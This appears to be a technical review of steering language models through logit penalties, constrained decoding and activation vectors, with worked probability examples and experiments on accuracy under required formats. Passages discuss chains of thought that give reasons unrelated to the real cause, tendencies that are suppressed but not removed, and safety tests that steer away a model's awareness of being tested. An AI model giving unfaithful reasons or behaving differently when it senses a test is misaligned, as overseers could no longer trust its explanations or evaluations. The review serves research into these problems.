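# What Happens When a Language Model Is Steered Off Its Natural Continuation: Coherence, Factual Accuracy and Hidden Reasoning

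## What it means to steer a model off its natural continuation

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. From a given prompt, it will produce some texts often, others rarely, and most practically never. Steering a model means intervening while it generates so that it produces text it would otherwise be unlikely to produce. Developers do this to enforce a fixed format or avoid a subject, and researchers do it to learn what a model's internal states are for. The side effects are harder to see than the intended effect. The text may become less fluent, drift away from the request or get facts wrong. A model that writes out its reasoning may give reasons that had nothing to do with its answer, and a tendency that no longer shows in the output may still be present inside the network.

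### How a model generates text

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The network takes the text so far, called the context, and computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Software then picks one token, appends it to the context, and runs the network again. The model therefore conditions on its own earlier output as well as on the prompt (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*), so an odd token early on becomes part of the context for every later token.

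The chapter *Large Language Models* uses the phrase "So long and thanks for" as its running example and cuts the vocabulary to four words to keep the arithmetic small. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax turns these into probabilities of 44, 33, 15 and 8 percent. Software that always takes the top token (greedy decoding) will write "all" every time. More often, software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, sometimes after dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 59 percent.

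The probability of a whole text y, given a prompt x, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The natural continuation of a prompt is the entire distribution of texts the unsteered model could produce. Asked about Lisbon, a model may open with the river on one run and with the earthquake of 1755 on the next, and both openings belong to its natural continuation. Comparing one steered text with one unsteered text therefore shows little about the effect of steering, since two unsteered texts would differ as well. Experimenters either average over many texts or decode greedily. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses greedy decoding, so that any difference between two outputs comes from the intervention, and its control is a run with the intervention set to zero.

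Between the context and the logits lie the layers of the network. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each token position has its own vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update within one layer in two steps, leaving out some rescaling:

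x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The attention step brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward step works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into logits. Elhage and colleagues note that whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it. This matters for steering because a vector added halfway through the network can reach every later layer and the logits.

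### Three places to intervene

Suppose a user writes "Tell me about Lisbon", and an experimenter wants the answer to turn to chess.

The most direct place to act is on the logits. The experimenter can add a fixed amount to the logits of "chess" and "pawn", or subtract one from the logits of "river" and "tram". Such a subtraction is a logit penalty, and an infinite penalty is a ban. Applied to the four-word example, the arithmetic runs as follows:

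| Next token | Logit | No intervention | Penalty of 2 on "all" | Ban on "all" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 44% | 10% | 0% |
| the | 0.9 | 33% | 53% | 59% |
| your | 0.1 | 15% | 24% | 26% |
| that | −0.5 | 8% | 13% | 15% |

The other tokens absorb the probability taken from "all". Their probabilities keep the same ratios to one another at this step, but the probabilities of whole texts do not. In constrained decoding, software recomputes which tokens to ban at every step. For example, if the output must be valid computer code, the software blocks each token that would break the grammar at that point.

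The experimenter can also leave the logits alone and change the activations, the internal vectors from which the network computes them. Activation steering usually means adding a vector to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at some layer and position, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the topic. Usually v is a difference of means, such as the model's average activation at the chosen layer on texts about chess minus its average on texts about other things. *Steering Awareness* (2025) builds topic vectors this way, contrasting the request "Tell me about" a given concept with 152 neutral words. Directional ablation, another form of activation steering, removes the activation's component along a direction instead of adding a vector. Its formula is h′ = h − (h·u)u, where u is the direction scaled to length one.

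Steering methods that share the basic formula differ in ways that affect the results. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares the best-known methods. Activation Addition takes its vector from a single pair of prompts and adds it at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every position during generation. Inference-Time Intervention works on individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. It selects the heads that best allow a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones.

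Steering strengths also aren't comparable across papers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* scales its vector to length one, *Steering Awareness* keeps the length the subtraction produced, and *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) multiplies by the size of the current activation. An α of 10 can therefore change the activation slightly under one convention and enormously under another.

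Experimenters can also steer a model through the text itself, by writing the opening of its reply, such as "The best way to understand Lisbon is through its chess clubs, because". This is called prefilling. The model receives the same sequence of tokens as if it had generated those words, and it continues from there. Experimenters can also insert text in the middle of a reply, or inside the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

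### Prompting, fine-tuning and the two kinds of model

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) uses "steering" for all deliberate, lightweight control of a model and sorts it by what it alters: the input, the weights, the internal states or the output process. Here the word means only an intervention during generation, which covers the last two classes and prefilling. Prefilling falls between the paper's classes because it changes text inside the model's own turn.

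A prompt changes the context, and through it the activations, but leaves the weights alone. It doesn't push the model off its natural continuation, because an answer to "Tell me about chess in Lisbon" is the natural continuation of that request. Fine-tuning continues training on new examples, which changes the weights and gives the resulting model a new natural continuation. Both methods are therefore useful comparisons for steering. If a prompt can bring in chess without harming the text and a steering vector cannot, the harm comes from the method and not from the topic. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses prompting and fine-tuning as baselines for activation steering.

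What counts as natural also depends on a model's training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Given "Tell me about Lisbon", it may well continue with a list of similar requests. Instruction tuning trains the base model further on instructions paired with responses, so that an answer becomes the likely continuation. Developers of assistants usually then train the model on human preferences and on reasoning tasks with checkable answers. The same vector or ban can therefore act on quite different distributions. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) test both the base and the instruction-tuned version of each of their models in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*.

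### Measuring the damage

A text is fluent if it reads as natural, grammatical language, and relevant if it addresses the request. Researchers commonly score both with an LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's output. The judge used by Yang and colleagues gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each. For relevance, 0 means unrelated to the instruction, 1 minimally or indirectly related, and 2 clearly and directly related. The judge also scores how clearly the target topic appears. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the topic (C), relevance (I) and fluency (F) scores, 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or zero if any of them is zero. A reply that says "chess chess chess" thus scores zero overall, even though it stays on topic. LLM judges can score texts wrongly, so Macocco and colleagues scored 1,200 texts by hand to check theirs.

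Factual accuracy is separate from coherence. The sentence "Lisbon hosted the first official Chess Olympiad in 1927" is fluent, and a judge might rate it as relevant, but the event took place in London. Most studies measure accuracy with question sets such as TruthfulQA or MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Macocco and colleagues object that multiple choice tests recognition and is a poor measure of accuracy in free writing. A steered model could keep its MMLU score and still include many invented facts in its essays.

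Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under some language model. For a text of n tokens, it is the probability of the text raised to the power −1/n, so if every token has a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Because steering alters the model's probabilities, Macocco and colleagues compute perplexity with a different, unsteered model. Perplexity is easy to compute and widely used, but it is an unreliable guide to fluency because repetition alone can lower it.

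All these numbers are meaningful only when compared with a baseline. Yang and colleagues subtract the steered model's score from the unsteered model's score on the same prompts, so that errors the model would have made anyway are not attributed to steering.

### False reasons and hidden tendencies

Many models write out a stretch of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which takes its definition from a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, says a chain of thought can be unfaithful by stating something that was not part of the real process or by leaving out something that was causally important. A faithful chain of thought can still be wrong, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately, as *FaithCoT-Bench*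 (2025) points out.

Researchers cannot directly observe the process that produces a model's answer, so they test whether the chain of thought reflects it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes one test, which plants a hint in the prompt and checks whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it. Another test alters the chain of thought and checks whether the answer changes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains that in faithful reasoning, information flows from the prompt into the chain of thought and from there to the answer. If the answer stays the same however the written steps are altered, the information probably went straight from the prompt to the answer, and the steps are justification after the fact. *Position* (2026), a paper on the self-consistency of language models, describes a third test, which changes the factors presented as decisive in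 the chain of thought and checks whether the answer changes as the stated reasoning implies.

Steering makes unfaithful explanations easier to identify, because the experimenter introduced one cause of the output and knows what it is. If the model with the chess vector explains that it mentioned chess because of Lisbon's famous Olympiad, the fact is invented and the reason is wrong, since it would not have mentioned chess without the vector. This is confabulation, which means inventing facts or reasons to support an answer reached in another way. The explanation is unfaithful because the written reasons don't match the causes of the output, whether or not the model intends to deceive. The model may have no way to detect the vector.

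The other question is whether steering removes a tendency or only suppresses it. Suppression keeps the tendency out of the output but leaves its internal basis in place, while removal eliminates that basis. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds an intermediate level, at which the internal representation is weaker but not gone. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on the term "machine unlearning", sets the strictest standard for deleting training data, under which the treated model must be indistinguishable, within a stated tolerance, from one retrained from scratch without that data. No intervention during generation can meet this standard, because the weights don't change and the original model returns once the intervention is switched off. It remains an open question whether the suppressed content is still present in the activations, and still has an effect, while the intervention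 runs.

Researchers can test whether content was deleted from a model or only suppressed by trying to recover it. Yoon and colleagues list procedures that have recovered supposedly forgotten content, including rephrasing the question, asking in another language, a little further training and targeted changes to activations. Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the content from the activations. If any of these succeeds, the content was only suppressed, provided that the same procedure does worse on a model that never had it. Without that control, the extra training or the probe might have created the content it seemed to recover. Failure to recover the content is weaker evidence, since a better method might have succeeded. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) also recommends testing inputs in which the target is absent, and measuring how strongly a signal shows in the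 output separately from whether it still distinguishes between cases.

### The kinds of evidence

Mathematical evidence comes first. It can establish how blocking tokens changes the probabilities of whole texts for any model, but not how much that matters in practice. Controlled experiments address that question by testing required formats, steering vectors, words banned from or inserted into a model's reasoning, and the reasons that steered models give. In these experiments the cause is known and there is an unsteered control, but the models are often far smaller than the leading ones. Studies of internal states come next, though a probe may read information that the model never uses. Developers' safety tests cover larger models and include attempts to steer away a model's awareness of being tested, but outsiders can seldom repeat them. Released products come last and show steering in ordinary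 use, mostly without a control.

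## Theory: how blocking tokens changes the probability of whole texts

Constrained decoding blocks invalid tokens one step at a time, which guarantees that every finished text obeys a required format or avoids a banned phrase. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that this generally also changes how likely the permitted texts are relative to each other. For example, if a model would normally write one permitted text twice as often as another, that ratio may change under constrained decoding.

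### Two distributions over the same texts

Let P(y) be the probability of a text y under the model's natural continuation of some prompt, and let P(valid) be the combined probability of all valid texts. P(valid) is also the chance that the unsteered model produces a valid text by itself. To restrict the model to valid texts and keep their proportions, one divides the probability of each by this single number:

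P_exact(y) = P(y) / P(valid)

Invalid texts get probability zero. This is exact conditioning, and Park and colleagues call the task of sampling from it grammar-aligned decoding.

Stepwise blocking works differently. At step t, the software sets to zero every token after which no valid text is possible. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, which we can call mₜ, the probability mass left on valid tokens. A text of n tokens goes through n such divisions, so its probability becomes:

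P_step(y) = P(y) / (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ)

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula. Exact conditioning divides the probability of every valid text by the same number, while stepwise blocking divides it by the product of that text's masses, which depend on the tokens already written. For two valid texts y and y′, the ratio P_step(y) / P_step(y′) therefore equals the model's ratio P(y) / P(y′) only if their masses have the same product.

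A small mass in the formula's divisor gives a text a large boost, so stepwise blocking favors valid texts that pass through points where the model was likely to write something invalid. Reddy and colleagues' formula therefore implies the opposite of the bias they describe, which is a push toward prefixes that are easy to keep valid.

### A worked example

Park and colleagues illustrate the problem with strings of five binary digits. The grammar permits 17 strings, 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through the simplest case, in which a model gives each of the 32 possible strings a probability of 1/32.

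P(valid) is then 17/32, and exact conditioning gives every valid string (1/32) / (17/32) = 1/17.

Stepwise blocking permits both 0 and 1 as the first digit, since each can begin a valid string, so m₁ is 1 and half of all generated strings start with 0. After a first digit of 0, only 00000 is valid, so the software blocks the digit 1 at each of the four remaining steps, and each time the mass left is 1/2. The product of the masses is 1/16, and 00000 gets a probability of (1/32) / (1/16) = 1/2. After a first digit of 1, the software blocks nothing, so those 16 strings stay at 1/32 each.

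| String | Unsteered model | Product of masses | Stepwise blocking | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| Each of the 16 strings starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| Each of the other 15 strings | 1/32 | none | 0 | 0 |

Park and colleagues saw the same effect in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. When they asked it for a binary string ending in 1, about 90 percent of its unconstrained strings ended in 1. Under stepwise blocking with this grammar, only about 30 percent did, because so many were 00000.

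The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far such a method moves the model. For a new distribution R, it is the average of log₂(R(y) / P(y)) over texts drawn from R, and it is zero if nothing has changed. Under stepwise blocking, half the draws are 00000, whose probability has risen 16-fold (4 bits), and the other half are strings whose probability has not changed (0 bits), so the divergence is 2 bits. Exact conditioning multiplies the probability of every valid string by 32/17, so its divergence is log₂(32/17), or about 0.91 bits.

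Reddy and colleagues prove the general identity behind the first figure:

divergence of P_step from P = average over texts drawn from P_step of [log₂(1/m₁) + … + log₂(1/mₙ)]

They call this sum the projection tax. Part of it is unavoidable, since any distribution confined to valid texts diverges from the model by at least log₂(1/P(valid)), and exact conditioning reaches that minimum. In the example, the grammar itself accounts for 0.91 of the 2 bits, and enforcing it step by step adds the other 1.09. Reddy and colleagues also show that the blocked distribution at each step is the closest one to the model's own that uses only valid tokens. Even so, these step-by-step choices do not produce the closest distribution over whole valid texts.

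### Penalties instead of bans

A finite logit penalty b shrinks a token's contribution to the softmax sum from e^ℓ to e^(ℓ−b), where ℓ is the token's logit, and so multiplies it by e^(−b). If its probability was p, the new probability is:

p′ = p·e^(−b) / (1 − p + p·e^(−b))

Equivalently, the penalty multiplies the token's odds, p / (1 − p), by e^(−b). With b = 3, this factor is about 0.05. A token's probability then drops twentyfold if it starts at 1 percent, to 0.05 percent, but only to 31 percent if it starts at 90 percent. A fixed penalty therefore reduces a token's probability by the smallest factor when the token is almost certain. A penalty on "river" will remove most casual mentions, but the word may well still appear after "Lisbon lies at the mouth of the Tagus, the longest".

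For a whole text in which the penalized token occurs k times, the probability becomes:

P_b(y) = P(y) × e^(−bk) / (D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ), where Dₜ = 1 − pₜ + pₜ·e^(−b)

Here pₜ is the token's probability at step t before the penalty. The numerator makes a text less probable each time the token occurs, which is presumably what the experimenter intended. The denominator again depends on the path, and it favors texts that avoid the penalized token at steps where it was likely. As b grows, Dₜ approaches 1 − pₜ, the probability mass that a ban would leave, so a finite penalty causes a milder form of the same distortion. The formula holds wherever the penalty is applied, including to words in a model's reasoning.

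### Continuing from a rare prefix

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two-token texts. A model writes AA, AB, BA and BB equally often, and a filter bans AA. Each remaining text should have a probability of 1/3, but stepwise blocking gives AB 1/2, because half of all texts still begin with A and must then end in B. If the model instead writes B after A with a probability of only 0.0001, AB should also have a probability of about 0.0001. Stepwise blocking still gives it 1/2, which is about 5,000 times too high.

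*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of this in ordinary programming. A model completes a line of Python that should compute the rank of a matrix with the PyTorch library. Its most likely completion, at 57.44 percent, is `matrix_rank`, a function that no longer exists in the installed version. The second most likely, at 19.21 percent, is the correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`. The software cannot block the token "matrix" at the start, because other existing functions begin with it. Once the model has written "matrix_", it gives "rank" a probability of 99.59 percent, but the software blocks that token, and nearly all the remaining probability goes to "power". As a result, `matrix_power`, which does something else, rises from 0.20 percent to 57.70 percent and becomes the most likely output.

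Forcing a token early can also do harm unrelated to proportions. Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and to reply only with a small object in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The format forces an opening brace, a field name and quotation marks where the model would naturally have begun with a sentence. When the model reaches the answer slot, it hasn't worked anything out and is continuing from a prefix it would hardly ever have produced. It answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14.

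All valid replies here share the same forced opening, so their probabilities up to the answer slot are identical and cancel out. Exact conditioning would therefore have left the model with much the same wrong answer. Reddy and colleagues propose changing the context by having the model write an unconstrained draft first and then produce the JSON object with the draft in view. This makes the formatting tokens likely and, in this example, raises the probability of 14 to nearly 1.

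### What exact conditioning would require

To sample from P_exact one token at a time, the software would have to know how likely each permitted token is to lead to a valid ending. Park and colleagues call this quantity expected future grammaticality. For a prefix, c is the probability that the unsteered model, continuing freely from there, ends up with a valid text. The correct probability of the next token is then:

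P_exact(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) = P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) × c(y₁…yₜ) / c(y₁…yₜ₋₁)

In the five-digit example, c is 1/16 after a first digit of 0 and 1 after a first digit of 1. Weighting the two equal probabilities by c gives the correct values, 1/17 and 16/17. Stepwise blocking in effect treats every c above zero as 1. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) describes this fault as a lack of lookahead.

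Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that the two methods agree at a given step exactly when c is the same for all permitted tokens. Permissive formats come close to meeting this condition, but formats with near dead ends do not. The methods can disagree even when each permitted token leads to the same number of valid texts. In one of the paper's examples, only "a" and "ba" are valid, so each first letter leads to one valid text. Stepwise blocking gives "ba" a probability of 0.4, but the correct value is about 0.06, because the model rarely stops at "ba" once it has written "b".

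In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured the gap for Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. They used total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no texts in common. The distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 on small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, and reached 0.996 on strings of balanced brackets. The bracket test is extreme because the unsteered model would produce a valid string only about once in ten million attempts.

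Computing c exactly means summing over every possible continuation. Some probability models allow a shortcut because the sum breaks into small independent parts. Park and colleagues explain that neural networks don't allow this, since each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. Nie and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-hard for general grammars, even if the model ignores context. This means it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no known efficient method.

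Rejection sampling avoids the calculation by generating texts freely, discarding invalid ones and keeping the first valid one. The result follows P_exact perfectly, but the average number of attempts is 1 / P(valid). Melcer and colleagues point out that this average grows quickly with length. If each token has a 1 percent chance of breaking the rule, a text of 1,000 tokens needs about 23,000 attempts.

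### Repairs

All practical repairs estimate c. ASAp, by Park and colleagues, learns it from repeated sampling. It begins as ordinary stepwise blocking, with every c set to 1 or 0. After each sample, it goes back over the tokens just written and lowers the estimates by the probability now known to lead to blocked text. In the uniform five-digit example, a single draw of 00000 corrects the estimate for a first digit of 0 from 1 to 1/16, and the proportions are right from then on. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values, but convergence can be slow. On some of their tasks the divergence had barely improved after 2,000 samples, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) judges the method impractical for this reason.

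AdapTrack, by Li and colleagues, backtracks to make corrections within a single text. When the software detects that "rank" is forbidden after "matrix_", it lowers the initial probability of "matrix" from 60.46 to 0.55 percent. It then keeps "matrix" with a probability of 0.55 / 60.46, or about 0.9 percent, and otherwise goes back and draws another token. The proof covers only the texts explored during decoding, so it does not guarantee the correct distribution over all valid texts. In the function-completion tests, backtracking required an average of 20 to 60 percent more model runs than stepwise blocking.

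Approximately aligned decoding, by Melcer and colleagues, also goes back part of the way after an error. They note that it is in the same family as stepwise blocking and ASAp, and that these methods differ in how much text they discard. Stepwise blocking deletes the offending token, ASAp starts over, and approximately aligned decoding goes back a random distance, usually to a recent point where several tokens were plausible. In a simulation with 27 equally likely strings and a severe set of bans, the divergence from the correct distribution was 0.38 for stepwise blocking, 0.15 for approximately aligned decoding and almost zero for ASAp.

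They also had Mistral-7B write short texts without a given vowel. Under stepwise blocking, the model kept starting words it could not finish. It wrote "necktube" for "necktie", dropped letters, and used Cyrillic characters that look like the forbidden vowel. Human raters gave these texts 3.56 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.52 for approximately aligned decoding and 4.68 for unconstrained text. ASAp often produced only a few words before its computing budget ran out. The test used only 25 prompts and one rating per text, but the misspellings are what the theory predicts when software blocks a word halfway through.

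The parser that determines which tokens to block holds information about c, which Özgü and colleagues use in a method called SHIM. They have the model write 1,000 unconstrained texts for a grammar and record the parser's state at each token and whether the finished text was valid. They then train a small model to predict validity from that state and the next token. During generation, the software adds the logarithm of the prediction to the token's logit. This correction is a logit penalty whose size varies from token to token. In the five-digit example, a penalty of ln 16, about 2.8, on a first digit of 0 gives exactly 1/17.

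Across 14 grammars for a small programming language, SHIM's divergence from the correct distribution was on average four to five times lower than that of stepwise blocking, at about the same speed. ASAp, limited to 100 samples, did worse than stepwise blocking on 11 of the 14. SHIM's results were weaker on database queries, where its simpler version came closer to the correct distribution than stepwise blocking on three of four queries and did worse on the fourth, the only one that combined tables.

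### Proportions and correct answers

Stepwise blocking provably distorts the distribution over valid texts, but the formulas don't measure whether those texts are correct. A method that restores the model's relative probabilities for these texts restores its errors along with its knowledge, and a distortion may happen to favor the right answer.

Experiments with the repairs have had mixed results. Park and colleagues found no strong effect on solving tasks. ASAp produced correct programs 38 percent more often than stepwise blocking on one set of problems and 73 percent less often on another, though it also converged more slowly on the second set. In *GrammarRL*, a 2026 paper on training models to work within a grammar, no sampling-based correction meaningfully beat greedy decoding on one task, and one scored 0.236 compared with 0.339 for greedy decoding. On a general programming benchmark,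 Melcer and colleagues' method solved 31.6 percent of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 30.8 percent for stepwise blocking.

Li and colleagues report much larger gains, but on a test designed to trigger the problem. They asked models for functions that had been given longer names, as in the PyTorch case. With one seven-billion-parameter model, the share of correct completions rose from 18 percent under stepwise blocking to 55 percent with AdapTrack. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the same model's score rose from 64 to 69 percent.

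*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that blocking generally improves answers, provided that the reasoning before the answer stays the same. This is plausible because stepwise blocking divides the probability of each valid text by masses that can't exceed 1, which never lowers it. If the correct answer is valid, it therefore becomes at least as likely as before. A wrong but valid answer may gain more, as 00000 does in the example, but the added probability comes only from invalid texts.

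This argument assumes that an answer outside the required format is worthless. That is true if a program has to read the output, but a person might accept "The answer is 14" in plain prose. The measured effect of a required format on accuracy therefore depends partly on whether the experimenter credits the unconstrained model for correct answers in the wrong format.

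## Experiments with required formats: accuracy under JSON and grammars

Blocking tokens shifts probability among the permitted texts, but only experiments can show whether the answers get worse. Most of these experiments compare a model's accuracy in free-form replies with its accuracy when it has to reply in JSON or a similar format. Researchers usually request the format in the prompt, and they may also have the decoder, the software that picks the tokens, enforce it by blocking. Only the blocking is steering, and much of the dispute in this literature is about whether the request or the blocking lowers accuracy.

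### The original claim and its weak points

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that required formats reduce accuracy on reasoning tasks. They tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, at three levels of strictness. The strictest is JSON mode, in which the decoder guarantees valid JSON. At the middle level, the prompt requests a format but nothing enforces it. At the loosest level, the model answers in ordinary language and then converts its answer to the required format. JSON mode did worst on most reasoning tasks, while conversion scored almost the same as free-form text.

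Some of the largest drops in accuracy came from the prompt alone. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76 percent in free-form text and 75 percent when the prompt only asked for JSON. It solved 49 percent when the prompt also specified a schema, the fields that the JSON object must contain. With a schema, Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87 to 23 percent, but Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89 percent.

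Several details weaken the claim. On a task that requires joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every reply. Because it gave its answer before its reasoning, the test measured the loss of the chain of thought more than any effect of JSON. Claude 3 Haiku's 23 percent is an average over nine wordings of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 23 points, and 60 percent of its JSON replies to these problems had parsing errors. Scores in JSON and in YAML, another data format, rose when Tam and colleagues had a model repair broken replies. But parsing errors don't explain every loss, since Llama 3 8B lost 38 points on the last-letter task although only 0.15 percent of its JSON replies failed to parse.

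GPT-4o-mini's results do not fit the paper's conclusion that stricter formats do more harm. The model scored higher on all three reasoning tasks when the decoder enforced a full schema than it did in JSON mode, including 92 percent against 87 on GSM8K. This may be because a full schema can set the order of the fields. On classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat free-form text. In JSON mode, for example, Gemini 1.5 Flash was much better at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, possibly because the format made answers outside the list less likely.

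Later papers criticize the prompts and scoring used in earlier studies. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) points out that prompts that request a format are often longer and more detailed than free-form prompts, and that earlier studies did not control for this. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that fixed rules for extracting answers often miss correct ones inside markup. Replacing these rules with an LLM judge on a set of math problems reduced the average accuracy loss from 10.1 points to 6.6.

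### Separating the request from the blocking

Lee and colleagues define the format tax as free-form accuracy minus accuracy in a required format. They measured it for ten models in JSON, XML, Markdown and the typesetting language LaTeX. Six of the models have public weights and 3 to 32 billion parameters. The other four are closed, available only through their developers' interfaces. The reasoning tests were MATH-500 (500 competition math problems), GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and ZebraLogic (500 logic puzzles).

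The key comparison runs the same format-requesting prompt with and without grammar enforcement. The drop in accuracy from the free-form prompt to the unenforced format prompt comes from requesting the format, and any further drop under enforcement comes from blocking tokens.

Lee and colleagues tested the open-weight models in 144 cells, which covered six models, three tests and four formats, each with and without enforcement. In each cell, they checked question by question whether the format had turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. Accuracy fell significantly in 72 cells and rose significantly in 4. Losses were most common in math (40 of 48 cells) and logic (26 of 48). Only 7 of the 48 science cells showed a significant change, but the science test had 198 questions, enough to detect only fairly large effects.

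Asking for the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of the 72 pairs of cells with and without enforcement, 39 show a significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect was already present with the prompt alone. Enforcement raised the share of validly formatted replies from 56 to 92 percent, but accuracy fell from 57.3 to 55.7 percent, compared with 61.5 percent for free-form replies. Failure to follow the format therefore did not cause the wrong answers.

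The formatted reply was shorter than the free-form one in 71 percent of comparisons, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Correct answers became wrong most often, in over 40 percent of cases, when the format had shortened or lengthened the reply the most. The pattern was nearly identical with and without blocking, so the request evidently changes how the model works through a problem, and often makes it write out less of the work.

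On 500 writing tasks, asking Qwen3-32B for LaTeX also lowered its writing quality score by 6.8 points, from 56.7. To check whether the LLM judge simply disliked markup, Lee and colleagues removed it and had the remaining prose scored again. The loss was then 7.8 points.

A few combinations improved under a required format, mostly because the free-form baseline was poor. Olmo 3.1 32B, for instance, answered 16 percent of the free-form logic puzzles by guessing, without any reasoning. A format with a field for reasoning prevented this.

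Three of the four closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, gained between 1 and 3 points on average from the format request, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2. But GPT-5.4 nano's math accuracy fell from 88.9 percent to 29.5 percent when the decoder enforced an XML grammar. The same prompts without enforcement lowered it by only about 3 points. Under the grammar, the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" and did no calculation. Enforced JSON caused no comparable drop, and GPT-5 nano scored 86.7 percent with the same XML prompt and grammar. Lee and colleagues suspect that the developer trained GPT-5.4 nano for structured output mainly on JSON, and that the skill did not carry over to other grammars.

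### Spare capacity and cut-off answers

Fan argues that how much a required format lowers accuracy depends on how close the task is to the model's limits. His main test uses 100 math problems from the hardest level of a competition set. In one prompt, 82 characters long, he asks the model to think step by step. In another, he requires a JSON object with fields for the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. In a third, he asks for the same content in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of the format from that of the instructions' length. The model can generate any token under all three prompts.

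| Model | Short prompt | Matched prose | JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Longer instructions alone lowered Haiku's accuracy by 8 points, and the format lowered it by another 28. Most of this loss came from a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply. Haiku hit the limit in 49 percent of its JSON replies, and nearly all of those were wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its accuracy rose to 84.0 percent, 4.7 points below its accuracy with the short prompt. This helps explain why Lee and colleagues, who also allowed 8,192 tokens and used simpler schemas, found no loss in the same model.

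GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence for a conflict between reasoning and formatting. The model never reached the token limit, and raising the limit barely helped, yet it scored 19 points lower with JSON than with the matched prose. The loss depended on how much the schema required. With a single field for reasoning, the model scored 58 percent, against 59 for free-form text. It scored 47 percent with structured steps and 36 with the full schema. In a separate run, it scored 51 percent in JSON mode without a schema, where the decoder does restrict the output, and 60 with free-form text. In this test, an elaborate schema in the prompt reduced accuracy more than a light constraint in the decoder.

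An analysis of 81 problems that models solved in free form but got wrong with the full schema supports the same conclusion. Missing reasoning steps were the most common fault, at 37 percent. Haiku skipped steps most often, while GPT-4o usually kept the right approach but made arithmetic errors.

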